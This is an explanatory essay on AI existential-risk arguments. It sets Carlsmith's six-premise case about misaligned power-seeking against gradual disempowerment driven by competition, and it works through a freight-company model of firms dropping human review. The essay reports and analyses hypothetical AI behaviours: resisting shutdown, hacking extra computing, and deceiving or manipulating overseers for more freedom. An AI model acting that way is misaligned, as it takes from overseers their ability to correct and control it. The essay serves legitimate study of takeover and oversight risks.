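# Gradual disempowerment through competition and the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

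## What does the six-premise argument claim, and what is gradual disempowerment?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Much of the writing on it concerns machines with the wrong goals that escape human control and take power. Newer work describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. Companies, armies and governments hand more and more of their work to AI for ordinary reasons, until humans have little say over what their own institutions do.

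Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out the older worry as a step-by-step argument. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. The philosopher David Thorstad, who co-edited that volume, thinks a central step of the argument lacks support, but in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he still takes Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation and works from it.

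### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It is planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

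Much impressive software is not an APS system. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves but models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it produces the plan as a step towards some objective. But several simpler programs can together form one APS system. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive made up of separate programs for drafting plans, predicting their effect on earnings, checking whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and so on.

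He then makes six claims about the years up to 2070. In plain words:

1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not, in actual use, seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
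4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in this way, and with high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in premise 2. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables happen to be flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables. The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would be very bad, but civilisation would survive it. Many AI systems of similar strength, competing and cooperating among themselves, would satisfy premise 5 if humans ended up with no power, so the premise doesn't require a single dominant machine. Premise 6 borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's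 notion of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith describes loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

Each premise after the first is conditional. Carlsmith asks how likely it is *given* that all the earlier ones are true, and this changes the questions a good deal. Someone asked cold whether machines will disempower humanity might give a tiny figure. Premise 5 concerns a narrower matter, namely whether things would go that far in a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. To get the probability of the whole chain, Carlsmith multiplies:

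P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The upright bar means "given". Multiplying the probabilities shrinks the result quickly. A reader who gave every premise 80 percent would get about 26 percent for all six together. Carlsmith's own figures gave roughly 5 percent in 2021, though by May 2022 his estimate was above 10 percent. Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions and gives them short names (Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment, Catastrophe). His versions work for disputing the premises one at a time, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would not generally give the right answer.

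The product of the six probabilities is the probability of one path to disaster. A future in which any of the premises is false adds nothing to it, however badly that future turns out for other reasons. Carlsmith notes that even a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI could occur without all six premises holding, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound for catastrophes of that kind.

### What counts as misaligned

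Premises 3 and 4 both contain the phrase "because of problems with their objectives". Premise 5 is about the same power-seeking, so the phrase applies there too. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the phrase means.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudges a share price, the designer didn't intend the loss, but the behaviour isn't misaligned because the AI was pursuing the right objective. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. The thief may be very competent, but at something the employer never wanted.

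Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a given behaviour comes from faulty objectives or some other fault. The term "intended" is also loose. He assumes that designers do not generally intend their systems to lie, steal or resist being switched off through the proper channels. If a designer thinks a system is quite likely to seek power in unwanted ways and deploys it anyway, Carlsmith still counts that power-seeking as unintended, though he concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". The argument therefore still covers cases where developers are reckless.

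Carlsmith uses "misaligned power-seeking" to mean active efforts by an AI to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many different agents achieve many different ends, such as money, computing capacity or influence. Most misaligned behaviour wouldn't threaten the whole future. In his example, an AI running an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one in certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the AI isn't trying to gain power, and engineers can take it offline. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its routing, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

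From this he defines two standards of safety with respect to power-seeking (PS). A system is *fully* PS-aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to engage in misaligned power-seeking. It is *practically* PS-aligned if it doesn't engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. The practical standard, which premise 3 uses, is considerably weaker, and whether a system meets it depends partly on circumstances. For example, an AI that would seize power in some strange emergency is practically PS-aligned as long as that emergency never arises. A system could meet either standard even if its designers had bad intentions or a society full of such systems would be unpleasant to live in. Carlsmith treats "making AI go well" as a much broader problem, most of which is outside the scope of his report.

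Carlsmith's reason for expecting a system with faulty objectives to seek power is a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. Power is useful for almost any objective, so an agent that plans and understands this will by default have a reason to acquire it. He presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim and lists it among the places where his own abstractions might mislead. Thorstad challenges this hypothesis. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. On his reading, the argument also requires that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that they would like having some power.

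That is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that AI will seize power just because power is useful. It may be slightly too demanding when applied to Carlsmith's argument, because his fourth premise concerns only *some* deployed systems and his fifth concerns their combined effect, so no single AI has to aim at ruling the world. Either way, the dispute is about what AI systems aim at and how far they would go to get it. The argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on the answer.

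### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors introduced the idea in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which says this could happen through incremental improvements in AI "without any coordinated power-seeking". The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version in July 2025 as a position paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

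Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve human preferences tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people for labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, reasonably content and able to work. The authors remark that this dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. Without this dependence, deliberate steering weakens too. In one of the paper's examples, a state that lives off taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation.

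The argument then holds that where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Problems in one area spread to others because economic power brings political influence, which can be turned back into economic power. Humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps to the point where they cannot secure their own subsistence. Kulveit and colleagues call that an existential catastrophe, and they stress that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes the political end point as an effective bureaucratic state governed by AI, with no mechanisms of democratic participation.

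The words "aligned" and "gradual" cause confusion. Kulveit and colleagues call whole economies and states "aligned" or "misaligned", whereas Carlsmith applies the words to the behaviour of an AI system. An economy could therefore be misaligned in their sense while every AI working in it is aligned in his. The two arguments also differ in the cause of disempowerment rather than its speed, despite the word "gradual". Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with bad objectives seeking power, while Kulveit and colleagues describe humans no longer being needed. Kulveit and colleagues do contrast their scenario with abrupt takeovers, but Carlsmith says he isn't assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and a takeover by misaligned machines that took decades would fit his premises.

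### The competition route

Several different stories now go by the name of gradual disempowerment, and they don't all raise the same difficulty for Carlsmith's argument.

In some versions of gradual disempowerment, people give up control because it is pleasant, even without competition from rivals. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, describes this version in an interview, Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. He says that handing a decision to AI might feel like a convenience or even a relief, and that each handover may make perfect sense on its own. The mechanism he finds most subtle is "agenda control", in which humans still make the choice but AI has already shaped the list of options. Loss of skill can also happen without competition. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never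 heard of* that people who stop practising what their AI agents do for them lose the ability to do it, and then have no one to turn to when the agents fail.

Other versions involve AI that is faulty in some way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how individual users can lose control by relying on AI, includes a mixed case. Teams of humans and AI assistants might produce work that systematically departs from the values people working alone would have expressed, and might still outcompete those people because the teams are faster or more capable. The damage begins with this distortion in the teams' work, and competition spreads it.

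In the competition route, rivalry alone causes gradual disempowerment. Firms and states that drop human oversight, meaning people's real ability to understand, check, change or stop what AI does on their behalf, gain an edge over those that keep it. Each AI still does what its operator intends, where the operator is the person, company or public body that deployed it. CBS News illustrates the pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose chief executive likes the staff and doesn't want to dismiss them, but whose competitor has bought robots that make cheaper hammers. The robots do what their buyer wants. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics, told the broadcaster that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do".

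This scenario is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue that obedient AI wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment, but they don't assume that every AI will be obedient. A period of rapid automation would probably mix all of these causes, with some systems misbehaving, some people glad to hand over decisions and some managers forced to by competition. The scenario assumes perfect obedience in order to isolate one cause. If a few AIs sought power for themselves, one could blame them for the result, and that is the kind of case Carlsmith's argument addresses.

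The scenario is also contested. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and how it relates to other concerns over AI alignment. One way to put the second disagreement is to ask whether Carlsmith's six premises cover the following case. By 2070, APS systems run most firms, ministries and armies, and each system does what its operator intends, but competition has still left nearly all of humanity permanently without influence.

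## How could competition remove human oversight if every AI does as it is told?

Suppose a freight company uses AI to plan routes, set prices and hire subcontractors, while a team of people checks the AI's decisions before they take effect. The AI is good at the job and does what the company wants, so the team rarely finds a mistake, but every shipment has to wait for the team's checks. Sooner or later a manager will ask whether the company still needs the team.

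The competition route starts with that manager's decision, and the later steps follow from ordinary commercial and political motives. The AI systems don't need to collude with each other, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

### Human review gets more expensive

When the stages of a process run one after another, the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose planning a shipment takes 90 minutes and a human check of the plan takes another 10. A firm that drops the check works about 1.1 times as fast. If AI makes planning ten times faster, planning takes 9 minutes and the check still takes 10, so dropping the check makes the firm about twice as fast. If planning becomes a hundred times faster, dropping the check makes the firm about twelve times as fast.

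This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to companies that are automating their own AI research. It concludes that each step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the last, so a company that holds back gives up more and more speed. Anthropic, for example, reports that its AI spends most of its working sessions waiting for human input. The paper's main concern is that a company will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned AI, but the speed-ups would grow in the same way if the AI were loyal.

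Time isn't the only expense. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out whether an investment in a start-up was sound. An experienced checker can judge sooner, but the extra wages sometimes exceed the value of the time saved. Catalini and colleagues expect the range of tasks that AI can do cheaply to grow faster than the range that people can afford to check. They call the gap between the two the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm gains by deploying AI whose work nobody has verified. Automation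 also removes the junior jobs in which future checkers would have gained their experience.

Human checks become less effective as well as more expensive, so a firm that keeps its reviewers may pay more each year and catch fewer mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects older research on people who supervise machines with today's AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. These agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a user can meaningfully read them. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and the less of the work they do themselves, the worse they get at spotting a fault or taking over.

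Both of these papers are largely about AI that makes mistakes or games its targets. The pressure to remove oversight would probably be greater if the AI were faithful and competent, because checking the work of an AI that makes no errors only adds cost. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) includes this step in a fictional sketch of the future. Human overseers check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies remove the oversight for efficiency. A firm that does this also loses people who understand how the business runs and could change its course, and that loss doesn't show up in the year's accounts.

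### How the practice spreads through a market

Now give the freight company some rivals. Firms where people review the AI's decisions start with 90 percent of the market and grow 5 percent a year. Firms that have dropped review start with 10 percent and grow faster, because they are cheaper and quicker. The odds, meaning the second group's share divided by the first group's, change by the same factor every year:

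odds(t) = odds(0) × ((1 + g_A) / (1 + g_H))^t

Here g_A is the yearly growth of the firms that leave decisions to AI, g_H is the yearly growth of the firms with human review, and t is the number of years. The starting odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9, and the two groups are level when the odds reach 1. If the firms that leave decisions to AI grow 8 percent a year, the groups are level after about 78 years. If they grow 30 percent a year, it takes about 10 years.

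| Year | Share without review if those firms grow 8% a year | Share without review if those firms grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 24% |
| 10 | 13% | 48% |
| 20 | 16% | 89% |
| 40 | 26% | over 99% |

This can happen without any firm failing. In the fast case, the reviewing firms grow by 63 percent over ten years, but their share of the market still drops from 90 percent to 52 percent.

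The size of the gap matters for any comparison with Carlsmith's premises because they run only to 2070. Counting from 2026, the firms without review would have to grow a little over 10 percent a year to reach half the market by then, and between 22 and 23 percent to reach 99 percent. With an advantage of two or three points, growth alone wouldn't get them to either share in time.

Firms without review can spread much faster if others copy them. In the slow case, if 5 percent of the reviewing business switches each year because its managers have noticed how well their rivals are doing, firms without review reach half the market in about 10 years instead of 78. This competition may also happen in several rounds. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone, so the reviewing firms in the example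 could have won an earlier round.

An agreement among firms to keep their reviewers would have to be binding to make any difference. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models a similar problem, in which firms decide how much of their work to automate. Each automated task saves the firm money but also lowers demand, and all firms share that loss equally. For example, suppose each of ten firms can automate one task, which would save it 3 and cause a loss of demand of 5. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving and bears only a tenth of the loss it causes, so it ends up 2.5 better off than if it hadn't automated, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 3 and loses 5, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none of them had. A firm that held out alone would lose 4.5. Automating is therefore each firm's best move even if every manager knows all this.

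The parallel with oversight isn't exact, because dropping review may not harm the freight industry at all. If so, the firms face no dilemma. They would all like to be rid of the expense, and any harm falls on people outside the industry who had no part in the decision. A binding agreement to keep review wouldn't help those people, because no firm would want to make it.

### States have rivals too

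The threat of losing a war can push a government to remove human oversight, much as the threat of losing customers can push a freight firm to do so. An army whose officers approve every action may be too slow for an enemy whose machines act at once. Andrew Critch's online essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells two versions of a story about this. In the first, two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically against any attack. In the second, human officers stand between the warning system and the weapons, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A malfunction leads to the same catastrophic war in both. The story isn't a pure case of the competition route, because something malfunctions. But it shows that people can stay in the chain of command without exercising any oversight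 in the sense that matters here, since the officers in the second version can't check the report and have no real choice about how to respond.

In civil administration, the pressure comes mostly from cost. A country that keeps human officials in its tax office, courts and licensing bodies pays more for a slower service than a neighbour that has automated this work, and companies can move to the neighbour. In another of Critch's stories, some countries loosen their rules to attract highly automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too or lose importance.

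A state that lives off AI profits can also do without taxes on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to today's rentier states, which live off oil or some other resource and can more easily ignore what their citizens want. It has less reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if it isn't hostile to them.

Mowshowitz agrees with most of the paper but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important. He thinks ordinary people have influence because, if the government ignored them, they could strike, vote it out, rebel, or not be around to do the work. This explanation is more robust, because many people who pay little tax still have a vote and some influence. It also fits the history of dictatorships, which have often served their people badly but still had to keep them alive and able to produce and fight. Automated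 factories and armies would remove that need too.

### What becomes of votes, strikes and purchases

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for the effect of deliberate steering, such as voting, and "implicit alignment" for the effect of an institution's dependence on people. For example, a company that needs drivers has to offer wages and conditions that drivers will accept, even if nobody there cares about drivers and no law requires it.

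In practice, explicit control is hard to separate from the influence people have because their work is needed. A strike by lorry drivers is a deliberate act, so it looks like explicit control, but it works only because deliveries stop. If AI can drive the lorries, the goods will still arrive during a strike. Consumer choice has a similar weakness, because people steer the economy by spending money, and most of them get that money by working. As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, companies have more to gain from selling to each other and to whoever owns the machines.

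Voting power is more durable, because the law grants it whether or not anyone needs the voter's labour. A majority could still elect a government that promised to restore human review. That government would have to find officials who understood the automated systems well enough to change them, and accept slower growth than its neighbours. It would also need a reason to keep its promise. Today that reason is partly the next election and partly the trouble that angry citizens can cause between elections, but citizens can cause less trouble as the state and the economy stop needing them.

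Culture matters too, because people need shared information and norms before they can object to anything together. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI competing with people as a source of art, decisions and companionship, and machine-made material coming to shape how culture changes. In the pure competition route, each AI produces the popular song or effective advertisement that its operator ordered. A studio that insists on human writers is slower and more expensive, so it faces the same competitive pressure as in the freight example. Meanwhile, the audience's tastes may shift, including how much it minds having machines in charge. Norms in favour of human control could slow this down, but Mowshowitz doubts they would hold, because they restrain only people and would work against strong incentives.

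### Money, rules and the freight ministry

Kulveit and colleagues expect the feedback between economic and political power to weaken resistance too. People might try to protect their place in the economy through legislation or public disapproval, but the companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of that profit on influencing laws and opinion. States might use AI to shape what citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

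Suppose a ministry regulates the industry in the freight example, and its inspectors can just about read every safety filing the firms submit. If filings grow in line with freight volume, in the fast case their number nearly triples in ten years and grows to about 21 times the original in twenty. The same staff can read about a third of the filings in year 10 and less than 5 percent in year 20. The minister can hire many more inspectors, make the firms wait, or let an AI read the filings and report to the staff. The third option is by far the cheapest. Even if the AI does exactly what the minister wants, the officials would end up knowing the industry mainly through its summaries.

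The ministry can also stop the shift. It could require every firm to review its AI's decisions, or charge a levy on unreviewed decisions equal to what a firm saves by skipping review. Once the two groups grow at the same rate, the factor in the formula is 1 and the odds stop changing. Under the levy, firms that had grown without review would keep their share. With the 30 percent growth rate, a levy in year 5 would freeze that share at 24 percent, and one in year 15 at 73 percent.

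By year 15, though, those firms also pay most of the industry's taxes and carry most of its goods. They can threaten to move to a neighbouring country, and they have far more money for lobbying than in year 5. The ministry could have imposed the rule most easily when unreviewed freight was a small part of the business, but few people saw a need for it then.

Competition acts less directly on the ministry than on the firms. No quicker rival within the country can take over the ministry's work, so the pressure comes through its budget, complaints from the industry and trade lost to foreign ports. There are also only about two hundred countries, and governments don't go out of business as freight firms do. Rivalry between ministries is therefore probably weak compared with the influence of the firms they regulate. The argument about states depends more on money influencing policy than on badly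 adapted governments dying out.

### What the example assumes

The formula describes selection, in which one way of doing things becomes more common because those who follow it grow faster. This requires four conditions, each of which might not hold.

Competition can remove oversight this way only if some firms drop human review while others keep it. If the law, insurers or customers keep every firm from dropping review, the share of firms without it starts at zero and stays there, however much faster such firms would grow. A single country can perhaps keep every firm from dropping review, but doing so worldwide is much harder.

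The practice also has to be heritable, which here means that it persists and spreads. A firm that works without review this year must be likely to do so next year, and its new branches and imitators must work the same way. This condition seems easy to meet, because software settings, contracts and management habits all carry over. It would fail if firms often brought their reviewers back, for instance after every accident.

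For competition to remove oversight, the cost gap has to last a decade in the fast case and most of a century in the slow one. Catalini and colleagues suggest it might not last, because when anyone can produce machine output cheaply, customers may pay more for output that somebody has verified and will insure. Verification could then become a firm's main advantage. If firms that kept review grew faster, the same formula implies that the practice of dropping it would slowly disappear. They don't expect this to happen by itself, and they call for liability rules that make careless firms pay for the risks they create. If AI is faithful and competent, however, accidents would be rare, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for a human check.

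Finally, there must be no effective regulator. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios on this point, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. It cites the historian Alex Roland's work on military technology, which compares an invention to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. People could resist through political movements, strikes or outright conflict, possibly well before the technology is ready.

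The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies, states and culture would each undermine attempts to protect the others. That is a reason to expect resistance to weaken over time, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail while people still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. The freight example doesn't help with this question, because it has no regulator unless someone adds one, and then the outcome depends on when the regulator acts.

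The formula measures how common unreviewed decisions are, but gradual disempowerment means that people lose control. A firm can stop reviewing its AI's decisions and still have owners who can sell it or dismiss its managers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that owners with truthful AI advisers would compete until they had lost control. To infer a loss of control from the formula, one must also show that people who no longer keep track of the decisions can't steer the results.

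### Critch's production web

The idea predates the term "gradual disempowerment". In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about an "ascended economy", a network of companies that operates without people and gradually stops taking account of what humans value. Critch's 2021 essay develops this idea in several stories about what he calls the "production web".

In the first story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, power and precision manufacturing, until they can operate without input from anyone else. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous pay-offs. The companies are hard to challenge in court because they provide consumers with plenty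 of cheap goods, and competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are better off. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up land, water and other resources that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details of the story and gets the same outcome each time. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that it gets back on course after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" means that it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anybody can be at the front. In the production web, the pressure to produce more and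 faster keeps the process on course. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would therefore achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and also reducing the competitive pressure.

In these stories, competition selects companies and their methods of production. It is less clear that the AI systems do what their operators intend. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are large and opaque networks of parameters, shaped by whatever made businesses productive in the early days, and that board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A reader could reasonably call that ordinary misalignment, since the shareholders presumably didn't want profits at the expense of their drinking water.

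The story can be changed so that each AI still does what its operators intend. Suppose a board tells its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the company down. The system warns that it will follow the directors' wishes less closely if it can't consult them. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, and every other board does the same while wishing that the others would stop. The boards have then consented to each step. This version makes a stronger case that people would lose control than that they would die out, since a loyal chief executive would surely warn its board that the water was running out.

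### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, developers will build new ones by copying or adapting old ones, and users will adopt some more widely than others. Selection could also be very fast, since a new generation of software can take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

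Here competition selects the AI systems themselves, which affects their objectives. In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their AI not to break the law, while some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An AI given the second instruction has more options, so it will tend to do better, and others will copy it. So far the AI is doing what its operator wants, however bad that is for everyone else, so its behaviour isn't misaligned in Carlsmith's terms.

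Hendrycks goes further and expects the most successful systems to deceive people, make themselves hard to switch off, and manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, all without any operator asking for it. If these traits spread because the systems that have them last longer, the result is misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith's premises cover. Hendrycks calls all such behaviour "selfish", but he also applies the word to cases without any intent, such as an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job. Only these milder cases belong to the competition route. He also says that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle and so stop the selection.

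In the freight example, by contrast, competition spreads the management practice of not checking the AI. That practice would take over the market even if every firm ran the same AI model with the same objectives. Kulveit and colleagues likewise allow that a whole society could drift while each AI in it pursues the local goal its operator gave it. In both cases, the AI's intentions stay the same because selection acts on what people decide to do with the AI.

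The two kinds of selection may be hard to keep separate for long. Human review is one way an operator finds out that an AI has started to pursue something other than what it was told to do. Once most firms have stopped checking, little would prevent the selection among AI systems that Hendrycks describes, and systems that were practically PS-aligned at the start might not stay that way. The pure competition route assumes that the AI keeps doing as it is told for decades after people have stopped checking it.

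## Which of the six premises would such an outcome fail?

In the freight company's hypothetical world of 2070, freight firms, banks, ministries and armies all stopped reviewing their AI's decisions long ago. Each system does what its operator intends, but nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its influence. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover this outcome, because premise 4 is false in such a world.

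### Premises 1 to 3

Premise 1 is true in such an outcome, since APS systems run the firms and the firms can afford them. In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith lists the kinds of planning and motivation an AI would normally need to seek power for itself. He thinks existing AI agents already have many of them.

Premise 2 is also true, and Carlsmith's reasons for it include the first steps of the competition route. He writes that people could keep doing some parts of an automated task, including oversight, and that this might be a useful check. But he finds it plausible that the pursuit of efficiency will lead to more and more complete automation, because slower humans will hold the system back. He adds that if a person's part in the work doesn't meaningfully constrain the system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it.

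The competition route may not need premise 2. Carlsmith gives a 20 percent chance that the premise is false even if APS systems are feasible, mainly because simpler or more specialised programs might do the work instead. Freight firms could stop reviewing the output of those programs too. The six-premise argument would then fail at premise 2, but people would still be losing influence.

Premise 3 is that alignment is hard, and the freight world could come about whether or not this is true. The premise would be false if researchers had found a cheap and reliable method of alignment in the 2030s, and true if alignment had stayed difficult but developers had been frightened enough to pay for it every time. The freight firms would act the same way in either case, because they want to save on reviewers' wages and waiting time.

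Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40 percent, given the first two. His calculation therefore excludes 60 percent of the futures with capable agents and strong incentives, though firms could still drop review in those futures.

### Premise 4

Premise 4 requires that some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways because of problems with their objectives. The freight systems seek power in Carlsmith's broad sense, since an AI ordered to expand a freight business buys depots, outbids rivals for chips and lobbies the ministry. Carlsmith notes that systems with sound objectives also have reasons to seek some forms of power, and that their objectives can determine which forms are acceptable.

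Premise 4 fails because the owners wanted the depots, the chips and the lobbying, so every system in this world is practically PS-aligned. The loss of human influence may well do more than $1 trillion of damage, but premise 4 covers only damage from power-seeking that the designers didn't intend.

A looser wording of the premise might not change this. Carlsmith suggests that one could, if necessary, talk only about unintended behaviour, or "perhaps simply catastrophic behavior, whatever its source". The freight firms would still be outside a premise about unintended behaviour. A premise about catastrophic behaviour might include them, although it would be hard to identify a single catastrophic decision by any one AI. Carlsmith's appendix also compresses the argument into three premises, but the last is about humans losing power to deployed systems that are not practically PS-aligned, so the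 shorter version leaves the freight world out too.

### Premises 5 and 6

The freight world fails premise 5, even though Thorstad's short name for that premise is Disempowerment and humanity does end up disempowered. In Carlsmith's wording, the premise begins "Some of this power-seeking will scale", and "this" refers to the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4. The freight world has no such power-seeking to scale, so the 40 percent probability that Carlsmith gives premise 5 doesn't apply to it.

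Premise 6 has the same limit. It is the claim that "this disempowerment", which refers to disempowerment by the power-seeking in premise 5, will be an existential catastrophe. It leaves open whether the freight world's outcome would also be a catastrophe, given that people chose each step towards it.

The word "disempowerment" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three mechanisms described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems may actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get things they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The freight world clearly involves disenfranchisement and, if people's wages disappear, probably incapacitation, but no AI there dominates people for its own ends. So if premise 5 said only that nearly all of humanity will permanently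 lose power, it would be true of the freight world. That wouldn't be enough to establish premise 6, though. According to Thorstad, Bales argues that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### The argument is still valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. To show that Carlsmith's argument is invalid, one would have to describe a world in which all six premises hold and no existential catastrophe occurs. In the freight world, a premise is false and there is perhaps a catastrophe anyway. This doesn't show that the argument is invalid, because a valid argument can have a true conclusion even when one of its premises is false.

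The probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe, but at least one premise fails)

Carlsmith's product of six numbers estimates the first part. The competition route belongs to the second.

Carlsmith makes some allowance for the second part. He would raise his 2021 estimate of about 5 percent by perhaps a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking catastrophes that don't strictly fit his premises. For example, a misaligned system might escape the laboratory without anyone deciding to deploy it, or somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity. But a footnote excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI that empowers "human actors in the wrong ways", so neither the 5 percent nor the extra point or two covers the freight world.

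A low probability for premise 4 does not imply a low probability of losing control. If a developer proved that none of its systems would ever seek power in unintended ways, that would rule out the path Carlsmith describes for those systems, but the developer still wouldn't know whether its customers would be in charge of their own companies in forty years.

### Whose intentions count?

The freight example is easy to classify because everyone involved wants the AI to do what it does. Many realistic cases are harder. If a freight firm orders its AI to bribe a safety inspector, the owner intends the bribe, but nearly everyone else would object to it.

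Carlsmith defines alignment only by the designers' intentions. In one of his examples, Bob wants to make as many paper clips as possible and builds Fred, a machine with the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to make paper clips. By this standard, an AI is also aligned if it bribes inspectors for an owner who built it to do so. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include what humans want collectively, and in that sense the same AI could be badly misaligned with the public.

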